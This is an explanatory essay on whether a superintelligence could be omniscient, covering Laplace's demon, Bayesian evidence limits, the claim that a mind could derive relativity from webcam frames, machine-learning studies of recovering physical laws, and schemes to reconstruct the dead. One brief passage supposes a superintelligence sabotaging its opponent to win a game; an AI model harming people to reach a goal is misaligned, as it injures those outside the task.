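# Assuming unbounded intelligence: omniscience and human motives in speculation about superintelligent minds

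## What does it mean to assume unbounded intelligence?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, in almost every domain. Philosophers, computer scientists and novelists have speculated about such minds for decades. Recurring claims include that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from a few frames of video, that it could reconstruct people who have died, and that it would seek revenge or glory. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence could get the knowledge that the first two claims require. The third is about what the mind wants, which is separate from how intelligent it is.

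The claims about knowledge rest on the assumption of unbounded intelligence, a habit of reasoning as if a superintelligence could know or do anything that nobody has proved impossible. In its extreme form, the assumption makes the superintelligence omniscient, meaning that it knows every past, present and future fact. People can reason from this assumption even when it conflicts with their own judgement. In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) recalled that the idea of a machine with complete power over humanity had dominated his thinking, even though he would have put the probability of that outcome well below one half if asked.

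### Two definitions of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early and influential paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among these fields as well as creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* also defined it by comparison with humans, as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

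*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) has since set a higher bar. On virtually any task, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable. Without this limit, in the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then giving it the problem.

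Both definitions compare a mind with human beings, so a mind could satisfy either while being ignorant of most facts. To outperform thirty thousand geologists on what a particular valley looked like in the Jurassic, it only needs a better answer than theirs, and that answer could still be wrong. Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they list the constraints: physical law, the speed of real experiments, the time and energy needed to move matter, imprecise measurement, and the limits that complexity theory and logic place on computation. They concede that such a list rarely settles concrete cases, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

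Even at the theoretical limit of intelligence, an agent would not be omniscient. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computation, which no computer can run. It starts out not knowing what world it is in and learns from observation. According to Genewein and colleagues, its predictions are guaranteed to have the lowest cumulative error on average over all computable environments, but that error is still above zero.

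The word "superintelligence" does imply a mind whose errors humans could not predict and exploit. In *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about superintelligent AI, gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence may be unable to give the exact figure, he wrote, but no human should be able to say in advance that its estimate will be ten per cent too low, because it would already have allowed for whatever the human had noticed. This is a strong claim, but it still describes the mind only relative to humans.

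### Laplace's demon

The idea of unlimited intelligence must therefore come from somewhere other than the definitions. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts, gives three reasons why people find it plausible: it would be suspicious if humans were near the maximum possible intelligence, AI already beats people at some tasks, and the world seems to run on regular laws, which a good enough mind ought to be able to exploit everywhere. The first two reasons support only minds well above ours. The appeal to regular laws, which is two centuries old, is the only one that points towards unlimited intelligence.

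In his *Essay on probabilities* of 1814, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and was vast enough to analyse these data. To this intelligence, later named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Laplace was thinking of astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in about April 1759. It did so some weeks early, but Laplace still counted the prediction a success. Laplace held that a single molecule of air follows its path as strictly as a planet does, and that the only difference is our ignorance.

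Laplace introduced his demon in a book about probability to explain why people need probability. He added that the human mind, for all its progress, would remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence. The passage describes what would follow if a mind had certain powers, but it gives no reason to think that any mind could acquire them.

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, spell out those powers for any system the demon wants to predict:

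- It knows the exact laws by which the system changes.
- It knows the exact state from which the system starts.
- It can calculate the result for any later time, arbitrarily fast.

They then invent two apprentices to find out what happens when a power is missing. Both can calculate without limit. The Senior Apprentice also knows the exact laws but has only imprecise measurements of the starting state. The Freshman has imprecise measurements and laws that are slightly wrong.

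Their test case is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the density of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman believes that each week's density follows from the last by the rule

r(next) = 4r(1 − r)

while the true rule, with ε = 0.1, is

r(next) = (1 − ε) · 4r(1 − r) + ε · (16/5) · r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two rules' results never differ by more than about 0.005 in a single week. Neither apprentice knows the exact starting density, so each begins with the same 1,024 possible values and runs all of them forward. The two forecasts overlap fairly well after two weeks and after four, but hardly at all after eight. By then the Senior Apprentice's forecast is still as informative as her measurements allow, while the Freshman rates what actually happens as very unlikely. This is one starting point in a toy system, and although Frigg and colleagues add a general argument, the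 example doesn't establish how much of the real world behaves this way. It does show that a mind can have the demon's infinite computing power without its power to predict, because the Freshman has infinite computing power and still makes forecasts that are worse than useless.

More intelligence would help with some of these powers much more than with others. A superintelligence would calculate better than people do, and would probably find better laws. But thinking harder about a thermometer reading doesn't make it more precise, so intelligence alone wouldn't reveal the exact starting state.

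### Evidence, reasoning, action and desire

The assumption of unbounded intelligence combines several separate questions, including what evidence a mind has, how well it reasons from that evidence, what it can physically do, and what it wants. We can infer little about the others from how well it reasons. A mind that reasons perfectly from three photographs still has only the evidence in those photographs. It might also design a perfect drug trial and still have to wait for the patients' results, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, experiments on living organisms run in real time wherever nobody can simulate them precisely enough.

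*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, distinguishes between predicting the world and steering it. Two minds that are very good at prediction will tend to make similar predictions, since they are predicting the same world, but two minds that are very good at steering may steer toward entirely different outcomes. So if we know that a mind is highly intelligent, we know a good deal about its forecasts and almost nothing about its aims. The claim about video frames therefore depends on evidence and reasoning, the claim about the dead depends mostly on whether the evidence still exists, and intelligence alone can't support the claim about revenge.

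The line between evidence and reasoning is the hardest to keep in view, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, makes it exact. In terms of odds the rule is

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, and it measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose it rains one night in five, so the odds of rain last night are 1 to 4, and a woman sees a wet pavement in the morning. The pavement is wet after 90 per cent of rainy nights and 30 per cent of dry ones, because a street-cleaning lorry sometimes comes by. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so the odds of rain become 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43 per cent.

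A superintelligence at the same window, knowing only what she knows and seeing only the pavement, would also arrive at 43 per cent, however intelligent it was. But it might well think to check the roofs, which she overlooked and which lorries don't wash. If roofs are wet on 90 per cent of mornings after rain and 3 per cent of mornings after a dry night, a wet roof has a likelihood ratio of 30, and on its own raises the odds of rain from 1 to 4 to 30 to 4, or about 88 per cent. This is an advantage of intelligence, and often a very large one, because people routinely miss evidence in plain sight or fail to think of the hypothesis that would explain it. But the superintelligence can use the roof as evidence only if the roof is in view, and an observation that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged for any observer.

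### Ceiling and headroom

Limits of this kind differ from task to task, so it is often more useful to ask how much better than us a mind could be at a particular task than how intelligent a mind could be. Heninger and Johnson define a task's ceiling as the best performance any mind could reach, and its headroom as the gap between present human performance and that ceiling.

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) leaves almost no room for superhuman skill. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and two careful players always draw. An attentive ten-year-old can play perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better. Chess leaves more room. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, gives a rating of 3545 for the program Stockfish and 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Under the standard rating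 formula, Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games against Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a point. This figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs. Perfect play is the limit in chess too, but nobody knows how far Stockfish is from it.

Headroom can also be small because the task is too hard for anyone. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather forecasting. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than a guess from the historical averages for the place. If no mind could do much better than that, the headroom is small even though people are bad at the task. Human failure may therefore mean that a more intelligent mind could do much better, or that no mind could, and we need an argument about the task itself to tell which.

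A ceiling on performance also depends on how the task is defined. Yudkowsky notes that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game of noughts and crosses might sabotage the other player. The proof that careful players draw would still hold, but it covers only marks on a grid. Anyone who argues that a superintelligence could not get its way because a task has a ceiling has to check that it would be confined to that task.

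### "Far above humans" and "unlimited"

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that much of the disagreement over superintelligence comes down to two pictures of intelligence. In a 2017 essay, which he has since updated in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he calls one picture "deistic". It treats intelligence as effectively a single dial, with rocks at one end and a god-like AI at the other, and assumes that omniscience, or something humans couldn't tell from it, is possible. The other, evolutionary picture treats intelligence as adaptation to some small part of the enormous space of possible problems. On this view, different minds suit different parts, and getting better at one kind of problem means getting worse at another.

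Hoel prefers the evolutionary picture and models his argument on David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, according to which whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every existing species in every environment, hardier than a tardigrade, faster to multiply than bacteria and better at hunting than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build such a creature, even though one can define it.

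The theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion, as Hoel admits, because it counts all possible problems equally, however unlikely they are to occur. If simpler problems count for more, as they do in the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed, then there is a best general agent, AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, so this shows that a good generalist is mathematically possible, but not that one is feasible. The rest of Hoel's case is empirical and now dated. His evidence included game-playing programs that each did well at a few computer games and badly at others. He has since accepted that single systems now do well across many tasks, and he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. Genewein and colleagues list feats of AI from 2026 that don't look like the work of a system confined to a narrow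 niche. AI wrote hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in a form that a computer can check, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

A reader commenting on Hoel's essay points out the larger gap in its argument, which is that trade-offs do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may well be a limit beyond which improving one ability means weakening another, but humans may be far short of it. Hoel's argument counts against the possibility of a mind that is perfect at everything, which Bostrom's definition does not require.

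The comment goes on to compare intelligence with speed. Nothing travels faster than light, yet the Voyager 1 probe, at about 17 kilometres a second, moves more than a thousand times faster than any human sprinter while staying below 0.01% of the speed of light. It would be a bad mistake to infer from the existence of a limit that machines must stay near human pace, and Yudkowsky warns against the same mistake about minds. His example is that a supernova has a finite temperature, but a flame-retardant suit still wouldn't protect anyone inside one.

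The opposite inference, from "far above humans" to "unlimited", is just as bad. People often make it from examples such as chess. But a program is about as likely to beat the world champion if machine abilities level off far above ours as if they never level off, so its victory gives almost no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

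## How much physics could a mind work out from a few observations?

The claim about video frames comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Yudkowsky. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, in a sequence timed for observers on Earth. People read the changes as binary digits. The changes stop after a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits, and physicists and cryptographers spend the next ten years studying them.

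The digits form a grid. According to one of the two leading theories, it is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives after ten years, and people work out rough laws of motion from the small differences between the two. The third grid adds information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid beings who are probably running our universe as a simulation, and humanity outwits them in three days of their time.

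Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence (one that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule) watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The superintelligence might still favor Newton's theory at that stage, but Einstein's would be "under direct consideration". It might even guess general relativity from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

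The story illustrates how much people could learn from little data if they thought hard enough, but it doesn't show that three frames would be enough. Even its geniuses don't fully know the aliens' physics after millennia of frames. They make further progress once they break into the aliens' network and read papers about their experiments.

### Considering a theory and having reason to believe it

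On a weak reading of the claim, general relativity is somewhere on the mind's list of hypotheses. This is easy to accept, because a mind that explored enough mathematics could write down Einstein's equations before seeing any frames of the apple. As Yudkowsky points out, Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it. On a strong reading, the frames give the mind some reason to believe the theory. Only this would make the feat useful, because a list with the right theory somewhere among billions of wrong ones doesn't help anyone predict or build anything.

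A computational physicist who blogs as titotal attacked the strong reading about fifteen years after the story appeared. He took Yudkowsky to mean that Newtonian gravity would rank near the top after three frames of an apple, and that general relativity would be fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. That goes further than Yudkowsky's wording, although "direct consideration" does suggest more than a place on an endless list of possible theories. The objections apply to any version of the claim in which the frames favour the theory.

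### What three frames contain

titotal grants a good deal. A single image rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two images, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, while some disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this the mind could infer a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to detect acceleration, since two positions give only one velocity. After that the returns shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

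But many theories predict a steady downward acceleration. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Objects might respond to a hidden property like electric charge, or simply accelerate unless something stops them.

Take the spaceship. Suppose that a camera records 30 frames a second, that each pixel covers half a millimetre, and that someone lets go of the apple at the first frame. If the spaceship accelerates at 9.81 m/s², the apple falls 5.45 mm by the second frame and 21.8 mm by the third, or about 11 and 44 pixels. If instead the apple is falling to Earth under Newton's gravity, the pull grows slightly as it descends. By the third frame this has added about 25 trillionths of a metre, which is less than the radius of a hydrogen atom. Both theories predict 11 and 44 pixels, so for this camera

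likelihood ratio = P(frames | Earth) / P(frames | spaceship) = 1.

The frames therefore give no reason to prefer either theory. Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's would be no easier, because their predictions for an apple falling near the Earth differ by less than one part in a billion.

titotal also argues that the video would count against Newton. Two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel and not towards each other, which is not what someone who had never heard of the Earth would expect if masses attract. To save the theory, the mind has to suppose that there is an object out of shot about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. He thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against this. That seems too strong, since a very large object need not be a complicated one, and a mind could easily suppose that the world extends beyond the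 edge of the picture. But the rival theories don't need the object at all.

A more direct test would be to watch the apples attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

F = Gm₁m₂/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass of an apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². titotal gets the force roughly right but seems to have forgotten to divide by the mass, so his next two figures are also wrong. Mercury's orbit rotates slightly more than Newton's theory can explain, and he gives the excess as 38 arcseconds a century, which was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. The modern value is 43, which general relativity predicts.

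| Quantity | titotal's figure | Corrected figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each apple moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide, in empty space | 5 days | about 30 hours |
| Mercury's excess rotation per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

None of these errors affects his conclusion. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is nearly 400,000 times smaller than one of the pixels above. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction between the two apples. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not help, because the apples alter the flow of air around each other, which could also make them drift together.

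Physicists got round such problems by building equipment to isolate the effect they were looking for. In 1798 Henry Cavendish hung a horizontal rod from a wire, with a small lead ball at each end, shielded it from draughts, and placed lead balls of about 160 kg beside the small ones. The rod could turn only sideways, so the attraction between the balls could twist it but the Earth's downward pull could not. The pull on each small ball was about one fifty-millionth of its weight, and the ends of the rod moved by up to a few millimetres. (titotal wrongly says that the rod turned by 50 millionths of a degree.) An AI watching a webcam would not see this experiment by chance. titotal accepts that an AI could get from the same experiments to the same laws far faster than people did, and that no real AI would have as little data as this hypothetical one.

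### Why thinking longer does not help

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, makes the point general. Let X be the fact of interest, such as which law of gravity holds. Let Y be the frames, and Z whatever the mind works out from them. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

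I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a witness reports the result but gets it wrong one time in ten. The result is one bit of information, and the report carries about 0.53 bits about it. No analysis of the report, however brilliant, can increase that amount. In the spaceship example, the frames carry no information about which of the two theories is true, so nothing a mind could compute from them does either.

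The theorem applies only to what the mind learns from the frames. A mind trained on physics textbooks would have another source of information about X and might recognise a falling apple on Earth at once. The theorem also doesn't imply that people extract most of the information in what they see. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit. He notes that one more binary digit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that a digit uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. He claims that human science is nowhere near the limit, which could well be true even if three frames of an apple carry no information about relativity.

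### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The limit Yudkowsky has in mind is Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It starts with every possible computer program and gives each program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It then discards the programs whose output conflicts with the data and predicts the next digit by a weighted vote of the rest. AIXI combines this kind of learning with a rule for choosing actions, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as the formal limit on how efficiently any intelligent system could learn from data. No computer can run either, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output.

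Solomonoff proved that his method makes few mistakes. If the shortest program for the process behind the data is K bits long, the method's total expected squared error is no more than about 0.35 × K, however many predictions it makes. For a program of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, that limit is about 2,800, while one uncompressed webcam frame contains millions of bits. This is the best mathematical support for Yudkowsky's optimism, since it implies that an ideal learner can't keep making large errors about a simple, lawful world for long.

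But the guarantee covers predicting the data, not finding the true law. Two programs that predict exactly the same digits keep the same relative weights for ever. If one is 20 bits shorter, the method favours it by 2²⁰, or about a million to one, whether or not it is true. So when two theories predict the same frames, an ideal learner prefers whichever it can describe more briefly.

### Is relativity the simpler theory?

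One reader objected that titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default for no good reason. The reader argued that an inverse-square force is compatible with both Newton's theory and Einstein's, and that Einstein's equations are short if curved geometry comes naturally to you. titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is much easier to simulate. Ease of simulation doesn't favor Newton's theory here, because Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length and not on how long it takes to run. It is less clear which theory has the shorter program, and the answer depends partly on the programming language.

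titotal later conceded that relativity is arguably the simpler theory for someone who knows what Einstein knew. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists what that was: the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and the equivalence principle, by which free fall is locally like having no gravity at all. The spaceship example is a case of this last principle, so a mind that noticed the tie between the two theories would have one of Einstein's starting points. It would still lack the other three. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing AI by giving it everything known before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. That would be a very demanding test, and yet it supplies vastly more evidence than a webcam and an apple.

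Besides the laws, a program that produces the frames must specify a planet, an apple and a camera, and where in the universe to find them. One reader suspected that these details would take up far more of the program than the laws do, so AIXI might favor messier laws if they made the whole program shorter. Another guessed that a megabyte would cover the details and that a gigabyte of video could be enough to find the laws, but nobody in the exchange did the calculation.

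Others replied that a picture contains more clues than titotal allowed. Shadows show where the light comes from. Coloured fringes at the edges of objects suggest that the three colour channels record the same thing at different wavelengths, and water drops on the apple bend light. A mind might use these clues to work out a theory of light, and then relativity. titotal objected that three colour channels are not a spectrum. He also revealed that both of his pictures were computer graphics, made by software that used neither theory of gravity. So such pictures can exist without relativity, though a real photograph might contain traces that a rendering lacks. The clues from light are the most promising route anyone has offered, but no one has used them to derive Einstein's equations from actual frames. Until someone does, the strong reading has no support beyond the general point that people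 don't use all the evidence they have.

### What machines have recovered from data

Present AI systems show that a system can predict well without having found the underlying law, though they can't settle what a superintelligence could do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to give the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, and one of them was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities,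 the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They then varied the number of past positions the network received. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the orbit's ellipse, as Kepler had, while one given only the last two represented the force, as Newton had. The 100-position network also made more accurate forecasts, so training for prediction alone would not have favoured a switch to Newton's approach. The researchers found the force inside the two-position network only because they knew what to look for.

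Results from video are more encouraging. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six video-generating models to show a hanging lamp during an earthquake, using 5,206 training videos and no explicit physics. A pendulum takes about 7 per cent longer to swing from 60 degrees than from 10, and five of the six models reproduced this effect when given two seconds of earlier motion, even though it accounted for less than one per cent of the motion in training. Given a single frame, only one model reproduced it, in three runs out of four. These models followed the law but didn't state it. By contrast, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, extracted explicit equations from simulated and real videos by repeatedly proposing equations and testing them.

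The amount of video a learner needs depends on the motion it shows. In *Physics from Video*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that obey z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0, where z is a position and the two constants describe damping and stiffness. They assumed that the learner already knows the form of this equation and only has to find the constants. One clip is enough for a system that swings back and forth as it settles, because it passes through the same positions at several different speeds, whereas a dropped apple passes each height only once. Systems that settle without swinging require three different trajectories.

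Video gives a learner no control over what happens, so other researchers have let AI systems run experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, where remembering a textbook doesn't help. For *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 such worlds and tested eleven language models in them. The strongest passed in about half. They consistently failed where the explanation involved something hidden, such as an unseen type of particle. A learner watching the webcam faces the same difficulty, because the Earth is off-screen.

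In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a simulated room where they could push objects around and build apparatus. The researchers altered one physical law in each of 14 scenes and didn't tell the models that there was a law to find. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of runs, and the other eleven models never did. Telling GPT-6-Astra to look for a law and giving it a clue raised its rate to 28.6 per cent. Allowing it five times as many turns didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40. Its rate fell to 4.8 per cent when it couldn't build apparatus.

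## Could any mind recover the past in full?

Laws of nature leave evidence everywhere, so a mind that fails to find one in one video can try another. But a conversation in 1800 happened only once, and whatever evidence it left may be gone. Inferring past states or events from present evidence is called retrodiction. Geologists, detectives and historians all do it, and a superintelligence would presumably do it much better. Some speculation, however, assumes complete retrodiction, in which the mind recovers everything about a dead person, including memories she never told anyone.

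### Plans to raise the dead

The idea is older than computers. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, called on humanity to unite in a "common task". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* describes this task as the literal resurrection of all the dead by science. He planned to do it by collecting matter. *Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology* (Prisco, 2015) includes translated passages in which Fedorov wants people to learn to direct every molecule and atom so that they can rebuild their fathers' bodies as they were before death. Some particles would have scattered across the solar system, and people would have to retrieve them. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) quotes him on returning particles to the creatures "to whom these particles originally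 belonged".

Most of the atoms still exist, but nothing marks an atom as having belonged to anyone. Two carbon atoms of the same isotope in the same state are indistinguishable even in principle, and many atoms have been part of several people. Fedorov seems to have realised that he needed a record of how the particles had been arranged, because he also wrote of "outlines" that vibrating molecules leave behind, though nobody has found any.

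The physicist Frank Tipler kept the arrangement and dropped the atoms. Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, argued that life will spread through the universe and steer its final collapse towards a state he called the Omega Point, where computing capacity grows without limit. Computers would then emulate the dead, and he held that a perfect emulation of a person is that person. (The scheme needs a universe that collapses. Astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of ours is speeding up.)

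Tipler offers two sources for the information. Signals from the past might carry every detail of every human life, which the computers could read, "ignoring the difficulty of extracting the relevant information from the overall background noise", though that difficulty is most of the problem. As a fallback, the computers would simulate every possible human being, which would have to include the dead, so they would need no information about any individual.

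The number of possible people is finite but enormous. A limit due to the physicist Jacob Bekenstein allows about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass and metre of radius, which for a 100 kg person in a sphere one metre in radius gives

2.6 × 10⁴³ × 100 × 1 = 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits.

So there are at most 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ states to run. Your great-grandmother would be one of them, but picking her out takes as much information as describing her. A library of every possible book has the same defect, because it contains a true account of her life along with every false one and nothing marks the true one. Tipler accepts that his method would also raise people who never lived in our world, but he replies that they lived in other branches of a many-worlds universe. That might satisfy someone who hopes to live again, but it doesn't recover any information about our past.

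The inventor Ray Kurzweil wants to bring back his father, Fredric, a conductor and pianist who died in 1970. Kushner reported in *When Humans & Machines Merge* that Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, along with a doctoral thesis. NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023) describes how the family digitised thousands of these documents for a chatbot that answers questions with lines Fredric wrote. They have found no recording of his voice. Kurzweil has also talked of using DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. His hope assumes that papers, genes and other people's memories together contain enough information to recreate his father.

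Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, are more explicit about what has to survive. They discuss "information-theoretic death", the point at which the information that made up a personality is irreversibly destroyed. They think cryonics, which freezes the body or brain, has the best chance of working because it requires the fewest assumptions about future technology. For people who left only records, they propose simulating all of human history and adjusting the simulation to match every available trace. Turchin, in *You Only Live Twice*, expects the result to be "very similar to the real past". But he and Chernyakov concede that uncertainty grows exponentially further back in time, so the method will not be enough before some date.

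They would fill the gaps at random. If no record shows whether a man's surname was Smith or Simpson, the machine picks one by a quantum coin toss. They argue that both men come back equally often across parallel worlds, but in this world the machine still gets the name wrong half the time.

### What the laws of physics preserve

Turchin and Chernyakov also mention a bolder route, which is to compute the past from the present on the grounds that "no information is ever lost in the universe". This premise is respectable. Leaving aside interpretations of quantum mechanics in which measurement has irreversibly random results, the fundamental laws always take different states to different states. If U stands for what the laws do to a closed system over some period, then

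state now = U(state then), and so state then = U⁻¹(state now).

If someone burns one of two different letters, the smoke, ash, heat and light must differ in some way depending on which letter burned. Even black holes probably preserve information, though physicists argued about that for decades.

But the second equation needs the exact present state of everything the letter affected. Suppose one word in the letter was either "yes" or "no", and the fire leaves its trace in 100 particles, each pointing up or down. The number pointing up is even if the word was "yes" and odd if it was "no", but the pattern is otherwise random. The information still exists, but only in a correlation among all 100 particles. Someone who has them all can read the word with certainty, while someone missing just one knows nothing about it, because the missing particle is equally likely to point either way.

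Small errors of measurement are almost as bad. If an observer misreads each of n particles with probability e, the chance of getting the word right is

½ × [1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ].

With an error rate of one per cent, this is 57 per cent for 100 particles and less than a billionth above 50 per cent for 1,000. A gram of soot contains about 5 × 10²² atoms.

Real smoke doesn't encode words this neatly, and ash can keep legible structure for a while, but thorough mixing has much the same effect. The physicist Don Page showed in 1993 that in a typical state of a large quantum system, any part well under half of the whole contains almost no information about that state. Chaos can also undermine backward calculations by magnifying small errors.

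Some of the missing particles will be light. Light that left Earth in 1800 is now about 226 light-years away, and nothing can overtake it. Turchin and Chernyakov accept that catching it would require faster-than-light travel, but suggest that a black hole might bend a little of it back. Gaia BH1, one of the nearest known black holes, is about 1,560 light-years away, so a few photons from 1800 might return around 4920. Even a telescope already in place 226 light-years away would need to be about 1.3 billion kilometres wide, nearly nine times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to make out an object one metre across, and it still wouldn't see indoors.

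### Two histories, one letter

Suppose that in March 1800 a woman called Anna writes to her brother that a fever kept her from Sunday dinner, and encloses a lock of her hair. She may have been ill, or she may have been well and wanted to avoid a guest. If she lies convincingly, she writes the same letter in both cases.

Suppose a historian who has read the letter and knows the family puts the odds of a real fever at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Then an apothecary's bill turns up for the following Monday. Such a bill would exist in 40 per cent of cases if she was ill and 2 per cent if she wasn't, so the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds become 60 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If the bill had been destroyed in 1850, the probability would stay at 75 per cent, even for a superintelligence, unless the letter held a clue the historian missed, such as shaky handwriting.

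The hair could settle other questions. In 2023 geneticists published Ludwig van Beethoven's genome, sequenced from locks of his hair. They found a strong inherited risk of liver disease and signs of a hepatitis B infection, but no explanation for his deafness. Anna's genome would similarly show her ancestry and probably her eye colour. It would not show where she was on that Sunday, because a genome does not record experiences, which is why identical twins can have different memories despite sharing almost all of their genome.

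Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much of a person an archive might preserve. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English text carries about one bit per letter. If each of Kurzweil's 50 boxes of his father's papers held 2,000 pages of 2,000 characters, the total would be about 200 million bits, or a fifth of Landauer's figure. That is surprisingly large, and such an archive would preserve something of the man. But bills and job applications overlap very little with what he remembered, and most people who ever lived left no writing.

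The answer depends on what counts as success. An exact reconstruction describes Anna's life as it happened, which is possible only if the surviving evidence rules out every alternative. A probable reconstruction might include a fever with 98 per cent confidence, and such claims will sometimes be wrong. A third kind of reconstruction only has to fit the records. If no record of Anna's childhood survives, a simulated Anna with an invented childhood would fit them perfectly.

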